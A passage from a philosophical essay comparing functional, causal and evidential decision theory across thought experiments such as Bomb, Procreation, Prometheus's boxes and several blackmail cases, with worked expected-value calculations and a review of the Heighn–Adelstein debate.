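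The simulation argument also gives an agent who expects to take Right no reason to switch to Left, even if the simulated agent is conscious, sees a bomb and cares about the original. If she expects to take Right, the original will almost certainly see a bomb too, so she should think there is about an even chance that she is the original. Taking Left would then mean a 50% risk of burning to death to save $100. She can conclude that she is almost certainly the simulation only if she already expects to take Left, in which case the argument may reassure her but doesn't change her choice.

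### Where Heighn and Adelstein got stuck

Adelstein, who posts on LessWrong as omnizoid, debated FDT there with Heighn. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn accepts that an FDT agent takes Left and argues that she is right to, unless she values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion. The bomb may already be in the box, but Heighn says the agent's decision is made twice, first in the predictor's head and then in her own. Heighn argues that if we want to use Guaranteed Payoffs, we should apply it the first time, when choosing Left virtually guarantees that she lives and keeps her $100.

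One reader replied that if the predictor is so accurate, the note is much more likely to be a lie than the bomb is to be there. That would be sensible in practice, but it avoids the question by changing the case.

Heighn's use of Guaranteed Payoffs also changes the principle. The simulated agent sees a bomb just as the real one does. If she applied MacAskill's principle to what she sees, she would take Right. She gets a different answer only if she counts how an empty box would benefit the real agent, which is how FDT would evaluate her choice.

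In his first reply, *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, Adelstein grants that FDT often describes the kind of agent you would want to be, but denies that it describes what is wise once you are in the situation. Heighn answers that these are the same question, because you can take Left only if your decision procedure does, which makes you a Left-taking agent. Heighn concludes that if it is best to be that kind of agent, it is wise to take Left.

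In his last post, *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, Adelstein identifies this as the crux and complains that Heighn asserts it without argument. That is a little unfair, because Heighn does give an argument, which shows that taking Left and being a Left-taking agent go together. But the two can still differ in value. Being a Left-taking agent is worth almost $100 in expectation because of how the predictor responds, whereas taking Left in front of the bomb kills the agent. The two values are equal only if she should still count the predictor's response when she can see what it was, and Heighn needed to establish that she should.

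Adelstein doesn't establish the opposite either. He says that an agent makes decisions only after she is in the situation, when the past is already settled. Heighn has already rejected this by counting the predictor's simulation as one of the places where she decides. *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3* repeats that the procedure "doesn't make the decision just once", and the discussion goes no further.

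A commenter on Adelstein's first reply suggested that the two sides might differ in their values. Someone who takes Left acts as if she cared equally about all the copies of herself, including the ones for whom the box is empty, while someone who takes Right cares about the copy who is looking at the bomb. Another commenter objected that FDT doesn't value anything, since an agent's values come from her utility function, and that a selfish FDT agent cooperates with her twin without caring about her. The first commenter replied that the suggestion was meant for cases like Bomb and the transparent boxes, where one copy makes herself worse off for the benefit of others.

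Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, thought the suggestion was fair but didn't think it covered the whole disagreement. An updateless agent can care more about some copies than others, but how much she cares about each can't depend on which one she turns out to be. For humans, it does seem to depend on that. Dai says that what humans should do about this is a big open problem. He doesn't think they can simply follow CDT, because a CDT agent who could modify herself would have an incentive to stop caring in that way.

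## Agents whose existence depended on a prediction

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver decides whether a traveller survives. In other cases, someone decides whether the agent will ever exist, again based on a prediction of what she would do much later. When she is eventually asked to give something up in return for her existence, nobody can take that existence away from her.

### Schwarz's Procreation

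In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines a man wondering whether to have children. The man is sure children would make his life miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. He values existing very highly, even if his life is miserable.

Suppose he gives a contented childless life a value of 100, a miserable parent's life 10, and never existing 0. Let t be the chance that his father's choice tracked his own, meaning that both men act on what the same procedure returns for this problem. If it didn't, assume that his father would have had a child anyway. The two possible outputs are then worth

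Have children: t × 10 + (1 − t) × 10 = 10

Stay childless: t × 0 + (1 − t) × 100 = 100 × (1 − t)

An FDT agent has children if t exceeds 90%. A CDT agent treats his father's choice as settled, compares 100 for staying childless with 10 for having children, and stays childless whatever t is. An EDT agent also stays childless, because he has observed that he exists and nothing he does now could be evidence that he doesn't.

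The threshold is lower if a father whose choice didn't track his son's might not have had children. If such fathers have children only half the time, an FDT agent has children when t is above about 82%.

Although the father made no prediction, his choice matters to the son's calculation because both follow FDT, and an FDT agent asks what would follow if FDT in general recommended staying childless. Schwarz thinks this makes Procreation stranger than cases where the agent counts only the effects of her own disposition.

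### Fathers, sons and family lines

Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives than CDT agents in this case. Suppose 1,000 fathers who follow FDT have one son each, and half of the sons grow up to follow CDT. The 500 CDT sons live contentedly at 100, and the 500 FDT sons live miserably at 10. In the hitchhiker's story, the refusers who reached the city also did better than the payers, but 990 out of 1,000 refusers had died in the desert. Here no CDT sons are missing, because the fathers didn't check which theory their future sons would follow.

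A reader of Schwarz's essay objected that the comparison is unfair because a CDT son can choose between a good life and a bad one, while an FDT son has to choose between a bad life and none. Some of FDT's defenders therefore give the father and the son the same theory. CDT sons then never exist, because their fathers would stay childless, while FDT sons exist and get 10 each. One defender also reversed the case by supposing that the father is known to follow CDT, which is supposed to mean that CDT sons never exist and FDT sons live happily. That version doesn't work, because a father who follows CDT stays childless whichever theory his son would follow.

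If theories run in families, we can also compare whole family lines. The CDT line consists of one contented man, whose life has a value of 100. An FDT line that lasts eleven generations has a higher total value, 110, but a lower average, and everyone in it is much worse off than he was. The son cares about his own life, so neither the total nor the average helps him decide what to do.

Two other readers argued that the case is impossible. The son has a reason to have children only because his own existence is at stake. His father had the same reason only if the grandfather faced the same choice, and so on back. At some point there must have been a first man whose existence didn't depend on any such choice. He would have stayed childless, so none of his descendants would exist. Schwarz replied that he didn't intend the case to be deterministic, and that the son only needs reason to believe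 that his father faced the same choice.

The objection succeeds if every man knows his place in the line. The first man stays childless. If he has a son by mistake, the son knows that his father was in a different position, so the son has no reason to think that his own existence depended on his decision. He stays childless too, and the same reasoning applies to each later generation.

But suppose no man can tell where he is in the line, so each considers himself equally likely to be any of N possible men. If their procedure returns "have children", all N exist, and each gets 10. If it returns "stay childless", only the first exists, and he gets 100, so the expected value is 100/N. Having children is better when N is greater than 10. This is the same 90% threshold as before, since a man's chance of not being the first is 1 − 1/N. Procreation is therefore coherent, but it requires the son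 to know too little about his family to tell where he is in the line.

### The sleeper

Adelstein describes a case with an actual forecast. Everyone in the world is in a deep sleep. A predictor simulates an agent to find out whether she would painfully cut off her own leg, for no benefit, thirty years after waking. Waking is very good for her, but he wakes her only if he expects her to do it. His predictions are 99.9% accurate.

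If waking is worth 100 and cutting off her leg costs her 10, the two policies are worth

Cut off the leg: 0.999 × (100 − 10) = 89.91

Keep the leg: 0.001 × 100 = 0.1

An FDT agent cuts off her leg, and would do so even if losing it took away almost 99.9% of the value of waking. Adelstein finds this crazy, because by then the agent has been awake for thirty years and the odds that she is awake are "already 100%".

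This predictor examines the agent herself, so nearly every agent who would keep her leg is still asleep. Like a traveller left in the desert, a sleeper exists even if the predictor never wakes her. We can therefore judge the case without deciding how good or bad it is never to exist.

In their earlier debate, Heighn and Adelstein discussed a predictor who creates an agent only if he predicts that she will cut off her legs. Heighn thought it perfectly fine to recommend cutting them off, because agents who follow this advice get more utility on average. That is true only if the average includes agents whom the predictor never created, because among those who exist, the few he was wrong about, who kept their legs, do best.

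### Prometheus and Azathoth

The LessWrong post *You're in Newcomb's Box* describes an agent who was created because of a prediction and whose sacrifice would be much smaller, only $100. She may take two boxes that each contain $100, or only the second. Before she chooses, she learns that a being called Prometheus created her. He looked through a large set of blueprints for human embryos and created only the people he predicted would take just the second box in this situation. His predictions were very accurate, though not perfect.

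Suppose he was right 99% of the time, and let L be the dollar value to her of living rather than never existing, excluding money from the boxes. One-boxing is worth 0.99 × (L + $100) and two-boxing 0.01 × (L + $200), so an FDT agent leaves the first box unless L is below about −$99, which means she gives up $100 if she is at all glad to be alive. A CDT agent takes both boxes, since she already exists and taking the first box as well gets her another $100.

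One reader tested this by changing the prizes. In his version, Prometheus creates only people he expects to choose horrible self-mutilation over $1,000,000. The reader would still take the money, because he already knows which kind of person he is and he cares about himself, even if people who choose mutilation outnumber people like him 10,000 to one.

The post then argues that everyone is in a similar position because of natural selection, which it calls Azathoth after a monstrous god in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. People exist because their ancestors had children. According to the post, if you would leave $100 behind to have been created by Prometheus, you should also have as many children as you can, by cheating or violence if necessary, to have been created by evolution. The post presents this argument as one for readers to refute.

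The best reply is that natural selection doesn't forecast anything. It favoured genes that had already spread, and whether you go on to have children made no difference to that. Some of the genes you inherited may both incline you to have children and have helped bring you into existence, but they are like the lesion that makes people want to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. An FDT agent smokes in that case, and for the same reason she can ignore Azathoth when deciding whether to have children.

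The post anticipates the objection that evolution can't think, and asks whether you would also refuse to "negotiate" with a physical law that determined what was in the boxes. This is fair, because a predictor doesn't have to be intelligent. If a law filled the box according to what your decision procedure returns, FDT would treat it like any other accurate predictor, but evolution doesn't depend on your decision procedure's output in this way.

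Another reader described a version of Procreation with a very large N, set on a planet where the argument would be stronger. Conditions there stay almost exactly the same for an enormous number of generations, and no generation can leave messages for the next, so people would have good reason to think that their ancestors had gone through the same reasoning.

### Already here

Anyone who deliberates about these cases already exists, or is already awake. Let e(π) be the probability that the agent exists if her policy is π, U(π) the value of her life under that policy, and n the value of never existing. Judged in advance, the policy is worth

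EU(π) = e(π) × U(π) + (1 − e(π)) × n

A theory that updates on the agent's observations sets e(π) to 1 for every policy, so only U(π) matters, and she keeps her leg and takes both of Prometheus's boxes. An updateless theory uses the value e(π) had before she observed anything. It favors giving up the leg and taking only one box, because those policies made her existence more likely.

The argument from precommitment is weaker here than in the desert. The traveller existed before the driver decided, so she could have signed a contract that would have helped her. Prometheus's agent never had that chance. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, make a related point about a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth. Once she is born, a CDT agent gains nothing by committing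 herself to one box. She would want to be a one-boxer only if she could imagine choosing her own genes before she was born.

An updateless agent whose existence depended on a prediction has to judge her policy from a standpoint before she existed. We can't justify this by saying that she would have bound herself to the policy if given the chance, because she didn't yet exist to be given one.

A reader of the Prometheus post defended ignoring the evidence that one exists, arguing that nobody can ever discover that she doesn't exist, whereas ordinary evidence can turn out either way. That doesn't seem a good reason to ignore it. A patient who wakes up after a dangerous operation is right to conclude that she survived, even though she could never have discovered that she had died.

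An updateless agent doesn't have to deny any of this. She can be certain that she exists and still decline to use that fact in judging which policy is best. One defender, a LessWrong user whom a commenter quotes under Schwarz's essay, put it more dramatically, arguing that a person facing such a choice might be real or merely hypothetical, and that her decision determines which. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he can do would make him hypothetical. He could see what the user probably meant, but didn't think it was relevant to rational choice.

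He is right that the agent can't make herself hypothetical. But unlike an agent who takes the bomb, a sleeper who cuts off her leg has already benefited from being someone who would do so. The predictor woke her because he correctly expected her to cut it off, and she has had thirty years of waking life. If half of all sleepers would cut off the leg and half would keep it, 999 out of every 1,000 who face the choice will cut it off. Still, nothing she does now can take away those thirty years, so she needs a reason beyond gratitude to give up her leg.

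### What never existing is worth

The calculation for Procreation gave never existing a value of 0. The starting point of the scale is arbitrary, so what matters is how far never existing is from the other two outcomes. If it is worth n, an FDT agent has children when

t > 90 / (100 − n)

If he sets n, the value of never having existed, at 5, he has reason to choose misery only if the chance that his father's choice tracked his own exceeds about 95%. If he sets n at 10, he is indifferent between a miserable life and no life, so he never has a reason to choose misery. If he dreads never having existed so much that he sets n at −100, the chance only has to exceed 45%.

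It isn't obvious that the formula should assign any number to never existing. Someone who never exists isn't badly off, because there is nobody to be badly off. Parfit argued in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* that causing someone to exist can benefit her even if never existing would not have been worse for her. If that is right, her life can be good for her without being better for her than never existing, and the formula requires a comparison that can't be made.

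A defender of FDT can reply that utility in decision theory measures what an agent prefers, not how well off she is. People care about what happens after their deaths, and can prefer a world that contains them to one that doesn't. The agent has this preference now, while she exists, so we don't need to ask what a nonexistent person would want. This seems enough to give n a value, but it makes FDT's advice depend on an unusual preference. *You're in Newcomb's Box* distinguishes between people who would hate to stop existing and people who would mind never having existed. Someone who fears death but wouldn't mind never having been born has no reason to give anything up in the Prometheus case.

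If an agent's life is instead much worse for her than never existing, her best policy is to take both boxes, because Prometheus is less likely to create two-boxers. A CDT agent also takes both boxes, but for a different reason.

One commenter suggested that an agent who already exists can't be uncertain about whether she exists, but can be uncertain about how many copies of her there are. In a large enough universe, her decision might affect that number. This approach avoids assigning a value to never existing, but it requires knowing how much she wants there to be more copies of her, and many people have no preference about that.

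### The chance that you are the simulation

Another argument supports much of the same advice without requiring an agent to ignore her observations. It starts from Neal's point that an agent facing a predictor may be the predictor's simulation, and Cooper and colleagues work out how far the argument extends.

Suppose the driver in the desert simulates the traveller standing at the cash machine. A CDT agent at the machine gives probability s to being the simulation, and she cares about the real traveller as much as about herself. If she is the simulation, paying causes the driver to rescue the real traveller, who gains $1,000,000 less the $1,000 fee. If she is the real traveller, paying just costs her $1,000. She pays when

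s × $999,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000

that is, when s is greater than 0.1%.

Her actual credence should be far higher. Suppose the driver ran one simulation. If she expects to pay, the simulation and the real traveller will nearly always both reach the machine, so s is about 50%. If she expects to refuse, the real traveller will reach it only about one time in a hundred, so she should be about 99% sure that she is the simulation.

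How to set s is less clear when the predictor runs a simulation only some of the time. Cooper and colleagues consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which a predictor who is 75% accurate flips a coin. On heads he fills the opaque box at random, and on tails he simulates the agent and copies her choice. "Halfers" give each side of the coin a probability of 1/2 and divide the tails half equally between the simulation and the original, so the agent has a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. "Thirders" note that there is one deliberating agent on heads and two on tails, and give each of the three a probability of 1/3. Even at 1/4, one-boxing is better by $249,250 in expectation for a CDT agent who cares about the original.

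A CDT agent with credences of the second kind can always endorse the policy that looks best in advance, if everything that depends on her choice does so through exact copies of her. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to dependence that isn't literally a simulation, as long as it changes smoothly with her probability of choosing each act. They show that if it jumps suddenly, sometimes no reasonable way of setting these credences will work.

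The result establishes only that she *can* endorse the best policy. In Bomb, the simulation argument gave an agent who expected to take Right no reason to switch, but it does give the sleeper a reason if she cares equally about the original. If she expects to keep her leg, the predictor has probably left the real sleeper asleep, so she should be about 99.9% sure that she is the simulation. Cutting off her leg would then wake the original. If she expects to cut, she is about equally likely to be the simulation or the original, and with the earlier numbers she still does better by cutting. Such a CDT agent would therefore cut off her leg whatever she first expected.

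The two routes lead to the same act for different reasons. As Cooper and colleagues explain, an agent who may be a simulation influences either her own physical choice or the prediction, but not both. An FDT agent treats her output as settling both. This matters if the simulation differs visibly from the original. If the traveller in the driver's simulation wears red shoes and the real traveller wears blue ones, an agent who sees blue shoes knows she is real, and on CDT she keeps her money. An FDT agent still pays, unless the colour of her shoes affects how she reasons.

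### Does the simulation feel the same, and does it care?

Neal assumes that consciousness depends on how a system functions, so that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person is conscious. If the simulation were a "zombie", which behaves like a person but has no experiences, the agent could conclude from having experiences that she was the original. Neal thinks she should then take both boxes.

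One reader of Adelstein's essay objected that if the agent can tell that she is conscious and the simulation isn't, this difference could affect her choice and make the simulation a poor predictor. But a simulation without consciousness would presumably also output "I am conscious, so I must be the original" and then refuse to pay. The prediction would be accurate, and the driver would leave her in the desert. A CDT agent who is certain that she is real can't avoid this outcome, but an FDT agent can, because her reason for paying doesn't depend on whether the simulation is conscious.

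Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might instead identify with anything that acts just as she does, whether or not it is a literal simulation of her. She could then give some credence to being the prediction. CDT's advice would hold even if the prediction were a zombie, though someone who knows she has experiences may find it hard to believe that she might be a few lines in a predictor's notes.

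It also wouldn't produce FDT's advice in Procreation. The son might be persuaded that he could be his own father, since the two men reason alike. But a selfish man in his father's position loses 90 by having a child and gains nothing from the child's existence, so a selfish son stays childless whichever of the two he is.

As Adelstein points out, the simulation argument also fails if the agent cares only about herself. But a hitchhiker with an even chance of being the simulation should pay if she cares about the real traveller roughly a thousandth as much as about herself, or more. The sleeper needs to care more. If cutting off a simulated leg hurts as much as cutting off a real one, she loses 10 whether or not she is the simulation, and has an even chance of gaining 90 for the original. She should cut only if she cares about the original at least 22% as much as about herself.

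Another reader gave an example of how selfishness changes once there are two of you. You are about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between one scoop of ice cream for itself and two scoops for the other. Before the copying, you want that copy to give away the two scoops, since you are equally likely to end up as either, but afterwards the copy who chooses would rather have the one scoop. The reader thinks this counts against this form of selfishness. It also explains why a CDT agent might want to change what she cares about before being copied.

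Some readers argued that an agent in the cases about creation shouldn't cut off her leg, because the predictor has to simulate her to make his forecast, so she will exist whatever she does. Neal notes that an accurate simulation would have to include the agent's surroundings, as even a broken pencil might change what she decides. The sleeper's predictor would therefore have to simulate thirty years of her life and much of the world around her. If that simulated life is conscious and as good as a real one, an agent who would keep her leg gets thirty good years anyway. She loses only what would have come afterwards, so she has less reason to cut off her leg.

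### When existence depends on an output

An agent has a reason of FDT's kind to pay for her existence only if the process that brought her about would have gone differently had her decision procedure returned something else in the situation she is now in. How much she should pay depends on how differently it would have gone. Let p₁ be the probability that she exists if she would make the sacrifice, and p₀ the probability if she wouldn't. Let V be how much better her life is for her than never existing, without the sacrifice, and c what the sacrifice costs her. If V is positive, an updateless agent makes it when p₁ × (V − c) > p₀ × V, or

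c / V < 1 − p₀ / p₁

For the hitchhiker and the sleeper, V measures rescue against death, or waking against sleep. The same rule covers all the cases.

| What determined whether she would exist, survive or wake | Largest sacrifice worth making, as a share of V |
|---|---|
| A driver who is right 99% of the time | About 99% |
| The sleeper's predictor, right 99.9% of the time | About 99.9% |
| A father whose choice had a 90% chance of tracking hers | 90% |
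| Prometheus, if he only looked for a gene that most one-boxers have | Nothing |
| Natural selection | Nothing |

The fourth row differs from the first two because a prediction can be accurate without depending on the agent's output. A Prometheus who reads an embryo's genes and knows how people with those genes usually choose is relying on a correlation like the one in the smoking lesion problem. To make the agent's existence depend on her output, he would have to work out how a person who grew from that embryo would reason decades later, which would mean modelling much of her life.

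His forecast would also have to cover what she does when she knows she exists and knows why. If he predicted only whether she would take one box from a stranger at the age of twenty, and she learns about him at forty, she may do as she likes. If she has changed how she reasons since he modelled her, or if he would have created her anyway, p₀ moves closer to p₁ and she should sacrifice less.

When these conditions hold, an updateless agent should act as if her decision determines whether she exists, if she would rather exist and make the required sacrifice than not exist. A CDT agent should do the same only if she may be the simulation and cares about the original. If she is certain that she is real, CDT gives her no reason to make the sacrifice, and she does not have to give up CDT because of these cases.

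The conditions almost never hold for human beings. Parents don't model how their future children will reason about such choices, and they usually decide whether to have children for reasons of their own, in circumstances their children don't share. So even someone who accepts FDT can decide whether to have children without worrying that her choice might mean she was never born.

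## Blackmail: refusing a threat that has already been made

So far, an FDT agent has gained by being someone who would make a sacrifice, as when the traveller pays the driver or the sleeper cuts off her leg. With blackmail, an agent who would pay attracts demands. She may do better as someone who would refuse, although refusing looks disastrous once a demand has arrived.

### Mechanical Blackmail

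Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who knows a secret that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that would publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once she starts the program, she can't call it off. It sends the target a letter and stops only if the target pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. She doesn't want to ruin herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay, and in the basic version her predictions are perfect.

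A CDT agent who receives the letter will lose $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she pays. An EDT agent also pays because, once she has seen the letter, refusing would be evidence that she will lose $1,000,000. The blackmailer predicts that both agents will pay, and so blackmails both.

An FDT agent asks what her decision procedure should return when she sees the letter. If it returns "pay", the blackmailer starts the program and the agent loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", the blackmailer, who never errs, doesn't send the letter and the agent loses nothing. She therefore refuses.

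Now suppose the blackmailer sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer, with probability ε. She still targets every payer. The expected losses are

Payer: $1,000

Refuser: ε × $1,000,000

An FDT agent refuses if ε is below 0.1% and pays if it is above. At 0.09%, a refuser expects to lose $900, so refusing is better. At 0.11%, she expects to lose $1,100, so she should pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares print the second figure as 0.011%, but that would make the expected loss $110 and favour refusing.)

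Under FDT, an agent should therefore refuse a blackmailer only if the blackmailer recognises more than 99.9% of refusers. The traveller in the desert had reason to pay if the driver was right just over half the time. The threshold is higher for blackmail because the target risks $1,000,000 to save $1,000, while the traveller gives up $1,000 for a better chance of keeping $1,000,000.

The condition is stricter still if the blackmailer doesn't target every payer. If she targets only one payer in ten, for example, a payer expects to lose $100, so refusing is better only if she wrongly targets fewer than one refuser in 10,000.

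When an error occurs, an FDT agent who judged refusal the better policy receives a real letter, refuses, and loses $1,000,000. Her position is much like that of the agent who takes the bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she would not want to switch to CDT just for this occasion, because she thinks a procedure that always gave in to letters would attract more of them. A CDT agent would want to bind herself in advance, and at an error rate of 0.09% she would pay up to $100 for a contract that forced her to refuse.

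### Paying $1 to avoid ruin

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a case in which a blackmailer demands only $1. You have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out, and a single payment would keep it secret. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, but not infallible, at predicting how people react. You are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not discourage anyone else. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. You might have avoided the threat by being a different sort of person, but you can't choose that now.

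Lowering the demand to $1 makes refusal look more absurd, but it also makes FDT less likely to recommend refusing. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses only if the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one refuser in a million. No human blackmailer predicts people that accurately, so in any realistic version the agent pays the dollar. If the blackmailer is that reliable, the agent refuses and faces ruin, and Schwarz's objection applies in full. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other would accept.

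Schwarz also suggests that pride can deter blackmailers. In his example, Stormy has found out about an indiscretion of Donald's. If Donald exposes her as a blackmailer, his secret comes out and both of them suffer, so he would rather pay, and she can count on that. But suppose Donald is proud, and would rather expose Stormy and suffer himself than submit. Then refusing is the best act given what he wants, even according to CDT, and if Stormy knows this she has no reason to blackmail him.

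Pride would defend against Mechanical Blackmail only if the target valued bringing the blackmailer down at more than $999,000. Pride is a more plausible defence against petty threats, where the harm isn't much greater than the payment demanded.

A proud CDT agent and a selfish FDT agent also behave differently when the blackmailer is bad at predicting who will refuse. The proud agent refuses however often she makes mistakes. If she wrongly targets half of all refusers, he expects to lose $500,000, while the FDT agent pays and loses $1,000. He may think the satisfaction of refusing is worth the loss, but someone designing an agent to keep its money would not.

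### A letter about termites

EDT and CDT agents both give in to Mechanical Blackmail. They part ways in XOR blackmail, a case from a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein that Soares and Levinstein use against EDT. ("XOR" is the logicians' term for "one or the other, but not both".)

An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000 in damage. A predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and whether she would pay if she received a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter if the house has no termites and she would pay, or if it has termites and she would refuse, but not otherwise. The letter explains this rule, and the agent knows that the predictor is honest. For simplicity, assume that he never makes a mistake.

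| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| No termites | Letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

An EDT agent who receives the letter treats her choice as evidence about whether she has termites. If she pays, she must be in the bottom left cell, so she has no termites and loses only $1,000. If she refuses, she must be in the top right cell and loses $1,000,000. She therefore pays, although paying does nothing to protect her house.

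A CDT agent sees that her choice doesn't affect whether the termites are there. If q is her probability that they are, her expected cost is q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 if she pays and q × $1,000,000 if she refuses. She therefore refuses and saves $1,000.

An FDT agent goes back to the chance of termites before any letter came, p, and compares the two columns of the table:

Payer: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

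Refuser: p × $1,000,000

If the chance of termites is 10%, an agent who pays expects to lose $100,900 and one who refuses expects to lose $100,000. The agent's decision affects whether she gets the letter when the house is clean or when it is infested, but not how likely termites are. She refuses because a policy of paying would only add a $1,000 loss when the house is clean.

Yudkowsky and Soares show how the two refusals differ by supposing that the house does have termites and asking each agent what would have happened if she had paid. The CDT agent says that she would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have lost another $1,000. Her answer implies that a predictor who never errs would have made a mistake. The FDT agent says that she would never have received the letter.

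An EDT agent pays even if she knows her own desires perfectly and knows she will pay, so the tickle defence, which lets her smoke in the smoking lesion problem, doesn't help her here. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, she can avoid paying only if she is already certain that she will refuse, so that she can't consider paying at all.

Among people who receive the letter, every payer has a sound house and every refuser has termites, which an evidential decision theorist might cite as a reason to pay. But this comparison leaves out people who would pay but get no letter because their houses have termites. An EDT agent who chose her policy before the letter arrived would compare the same two totals as the FDT agent and refuse. The mistake of paying therefore depends on taking the letter into account first and then treating the response to it as evidence about termites.

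### Threats and promises

Despite its name, XOR blackmail doesn't involve a threat, because the predictor won't bring in termites if the agent refuses. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier describes a threat as a conditional intention to retaliate. The retaliation must hurt the other person enough that he would rather give in. For the threats that interest Gauthier, it must also hurt the person who makes the threat, so that she would be better off not retaliating.

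Gauthier gives the example of two farmers who share a lane to the public road and maintain it together. One decides to stop because he expects the other to keep repairing it for her own sake. She threatens to let it fall apart. If he believes her, he keeps helping. If he stops anyway, she can maintain the lane alone, which is a nuisance, or carry out her threat and lose the use of it, which is worse.

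Like a threat, a promise to pay the driver commits the traveller to an act that she will later have reason to avoid. But a promise that works has to be kept, so the traveller hands over $1,000 after the driver has already given her what she wanted. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so the farmer would let the lane fall apart only if her neighbour refused her.

This is why Gauthier treats them differently. A failed threat doesn't pass his test for assurances, because carrying it out leaves the farmer worse off than if she had said nothing. He concludes that she can't rationally carry it out, and that if she knows this, she can't sincerely make it either. He admits that this result is somewhat embarrassing, because he had previously defended nuclear deterrence.

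Gauthier considers a repair, on which it is rational to do whatever was a good bet when you committed to it. Suppose that exchanging help at harvest would give a farmer an 80% chance of ending up with 8 and a 20% chance of ending up with 0. Without the exchange she gets 5. The exchange is worth 6.4 to her in expectation, so she would like to promise her help. But her neighbour will agree only if she promises to help whatever happens, and if she is unlucky, keeping her word leaves her with 0 instead of 5. The repair would let her make the promise, because keeping it would be rational even then. But it would also be rational for her to carry out a failed threat if the threat was a good bet when she made it.

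Gauthier once defended this principle but now rejects it. The farmer whose threat has failed has learned that making it was a mistake, while someone keeping an ordinary promise has usually got what she hoped for. But a firm that always retaliates when competitors cut their prices may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. In that case, retaliating is rational by Gauthier's test.

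An updateless agent carries out a failed threat if threatening and then following through was the best policy in advance, even if this was the only threat she ever made. FDT therefore makes an agent harder to blackmail but can also make her a more credible blackmailer. In a reply to Gauthier, MacIntosh also holds that the correct theory would count both assurances and threats as rational, though he argues that Gauthier's own theories count neither as rational.

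### Parfit's coconut and the armed robber

Parfit tests Gauthier's view with two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One always carries out his threats and hopes to make the other his slave by threatening to set off a bomb. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. This should work, since threatening him is pointless. But in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

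Parfit thinks the second man should obviously hand over the coconut. He adds that ignoring threats may already have saved the man's life once, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so giving in would not lead to slavery. Gauthier at first accepted that refusing and dying would be rational, but later revised his view.

FDT may well support Parfit's conclusion here. The threat came from a lapse, so it didn't depend on a prediction that the second man would give in. If he can tell a lapse from a calculated threat, his best policy is to give in to lapses and ignore all other threats. This would usually encourage people to fake lapses, but these two can read each other's intentions. If he can't tell the difference, he needs one policy for both, and under FDT he should ignore all threats when avoiding slavery is worth the small risk of dying over a coconut.

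In Parfit's other case, based on Schelling, a man drugs himself into temporary insanity to defeat a robber who has threatened to start killing the man's children. Giving in wouldn't make the family safe, because the robber might kill them all to avoid being caught. The drug makes that less likely too, since the robber can see that the man is in no state to call the police.

When the man takes the drug, the robber has already made his threat but has not yet killed anyone and can still change his plans. So the drug has good effects, and a CDT agent takes it. An FDT agent wouldn't need the drug if the robber could see that her reasoning would lead her to refuse. But a stranger with a gun probably can't see this, so she should take it too.

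Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) examines how bargainers can gain by visibly giving up some of their options. A victim can benefit from being unable to give in, and someone who makes threats can benefit from being unable to back down. The blackmailer's unstoppable program keeps her from backing down. Without it, she would still have to decide whether to publish once her target had refused. Publishing would then cost her $1,000,000 and gain her nothing, so a target who knew that she followed CDT could safely ignore her.

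### What happens if she refuses

An FDT agent pays the driver $1,000 and refuses to pay the blackmailer $1,000. Each of them could say "pay me, or you will lose $1,000,000", and each acts on a forecast of whether she will pay. With perfect predictors, the outcomes are

| | If she would pay | If she would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Rescues her, she loses $1,000 | Leaves her, she loses $1,000,000 |
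| Blackmailer | Threatens her, she loses $1,000 | Ignores her, she loses nothing |

The driver makes an offer because the hitchhiker would be in trouble without him, while the blackmailer makes a threat because her victim would be fine without her. To distinguish threats from offers in general, we need a baseline, a description of what would have happened otherwise. Gauthier compares carrying out a commitment with how things would have gone without one. On this view, a farmer who says "I won't help with your harvest unless you help with mine" isn't threatening anyone, because she wouldn't help without an agreement.

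The lane example is less clear. If the baseline is what the farmer would do on her own once her neighbour stopped helping, she would keep up the lane, so saying she will let it fall apart is a threat. If the baseline is the arrangement they have always had, the neighbour is making things worse, and she is only refusing to let him take advantage of her. He could describe his plan as simply a decision to stop doing unpaid work.

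An FDT agent facing a single predictor needs to know what he would do if he expected her to refuse. If a driver charges people he expects to pay, but would rescue her even if he expected her not to, she should refuse to pay, even though the rescue benefits her.

A single demand can also mix payment for a rescue with blackmail. Suppose the driver would accept $500, but asks for $1,000 if he expects the hitchhiker to agree. The first $500 pays for her rescue, but the rest is more like blackmail, since he demands it only because he expects her to give in. She would do better with a policy of paying $500 and no more, if he would respond by lowering his price. The driver has a similar incentive to never lower it, if she would respond by paying. FDT gives clear advice when only one of them adapts to the other.

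### When threatening pays

We can also do the sum from the threatener's side. Let c be her probability that the target will comply, g what she gains if he does, and k what it costs her to carry out the threat if he doesn't. Assuming that she will carry it out, threatening pays only if

c × g > (1 − c) × k

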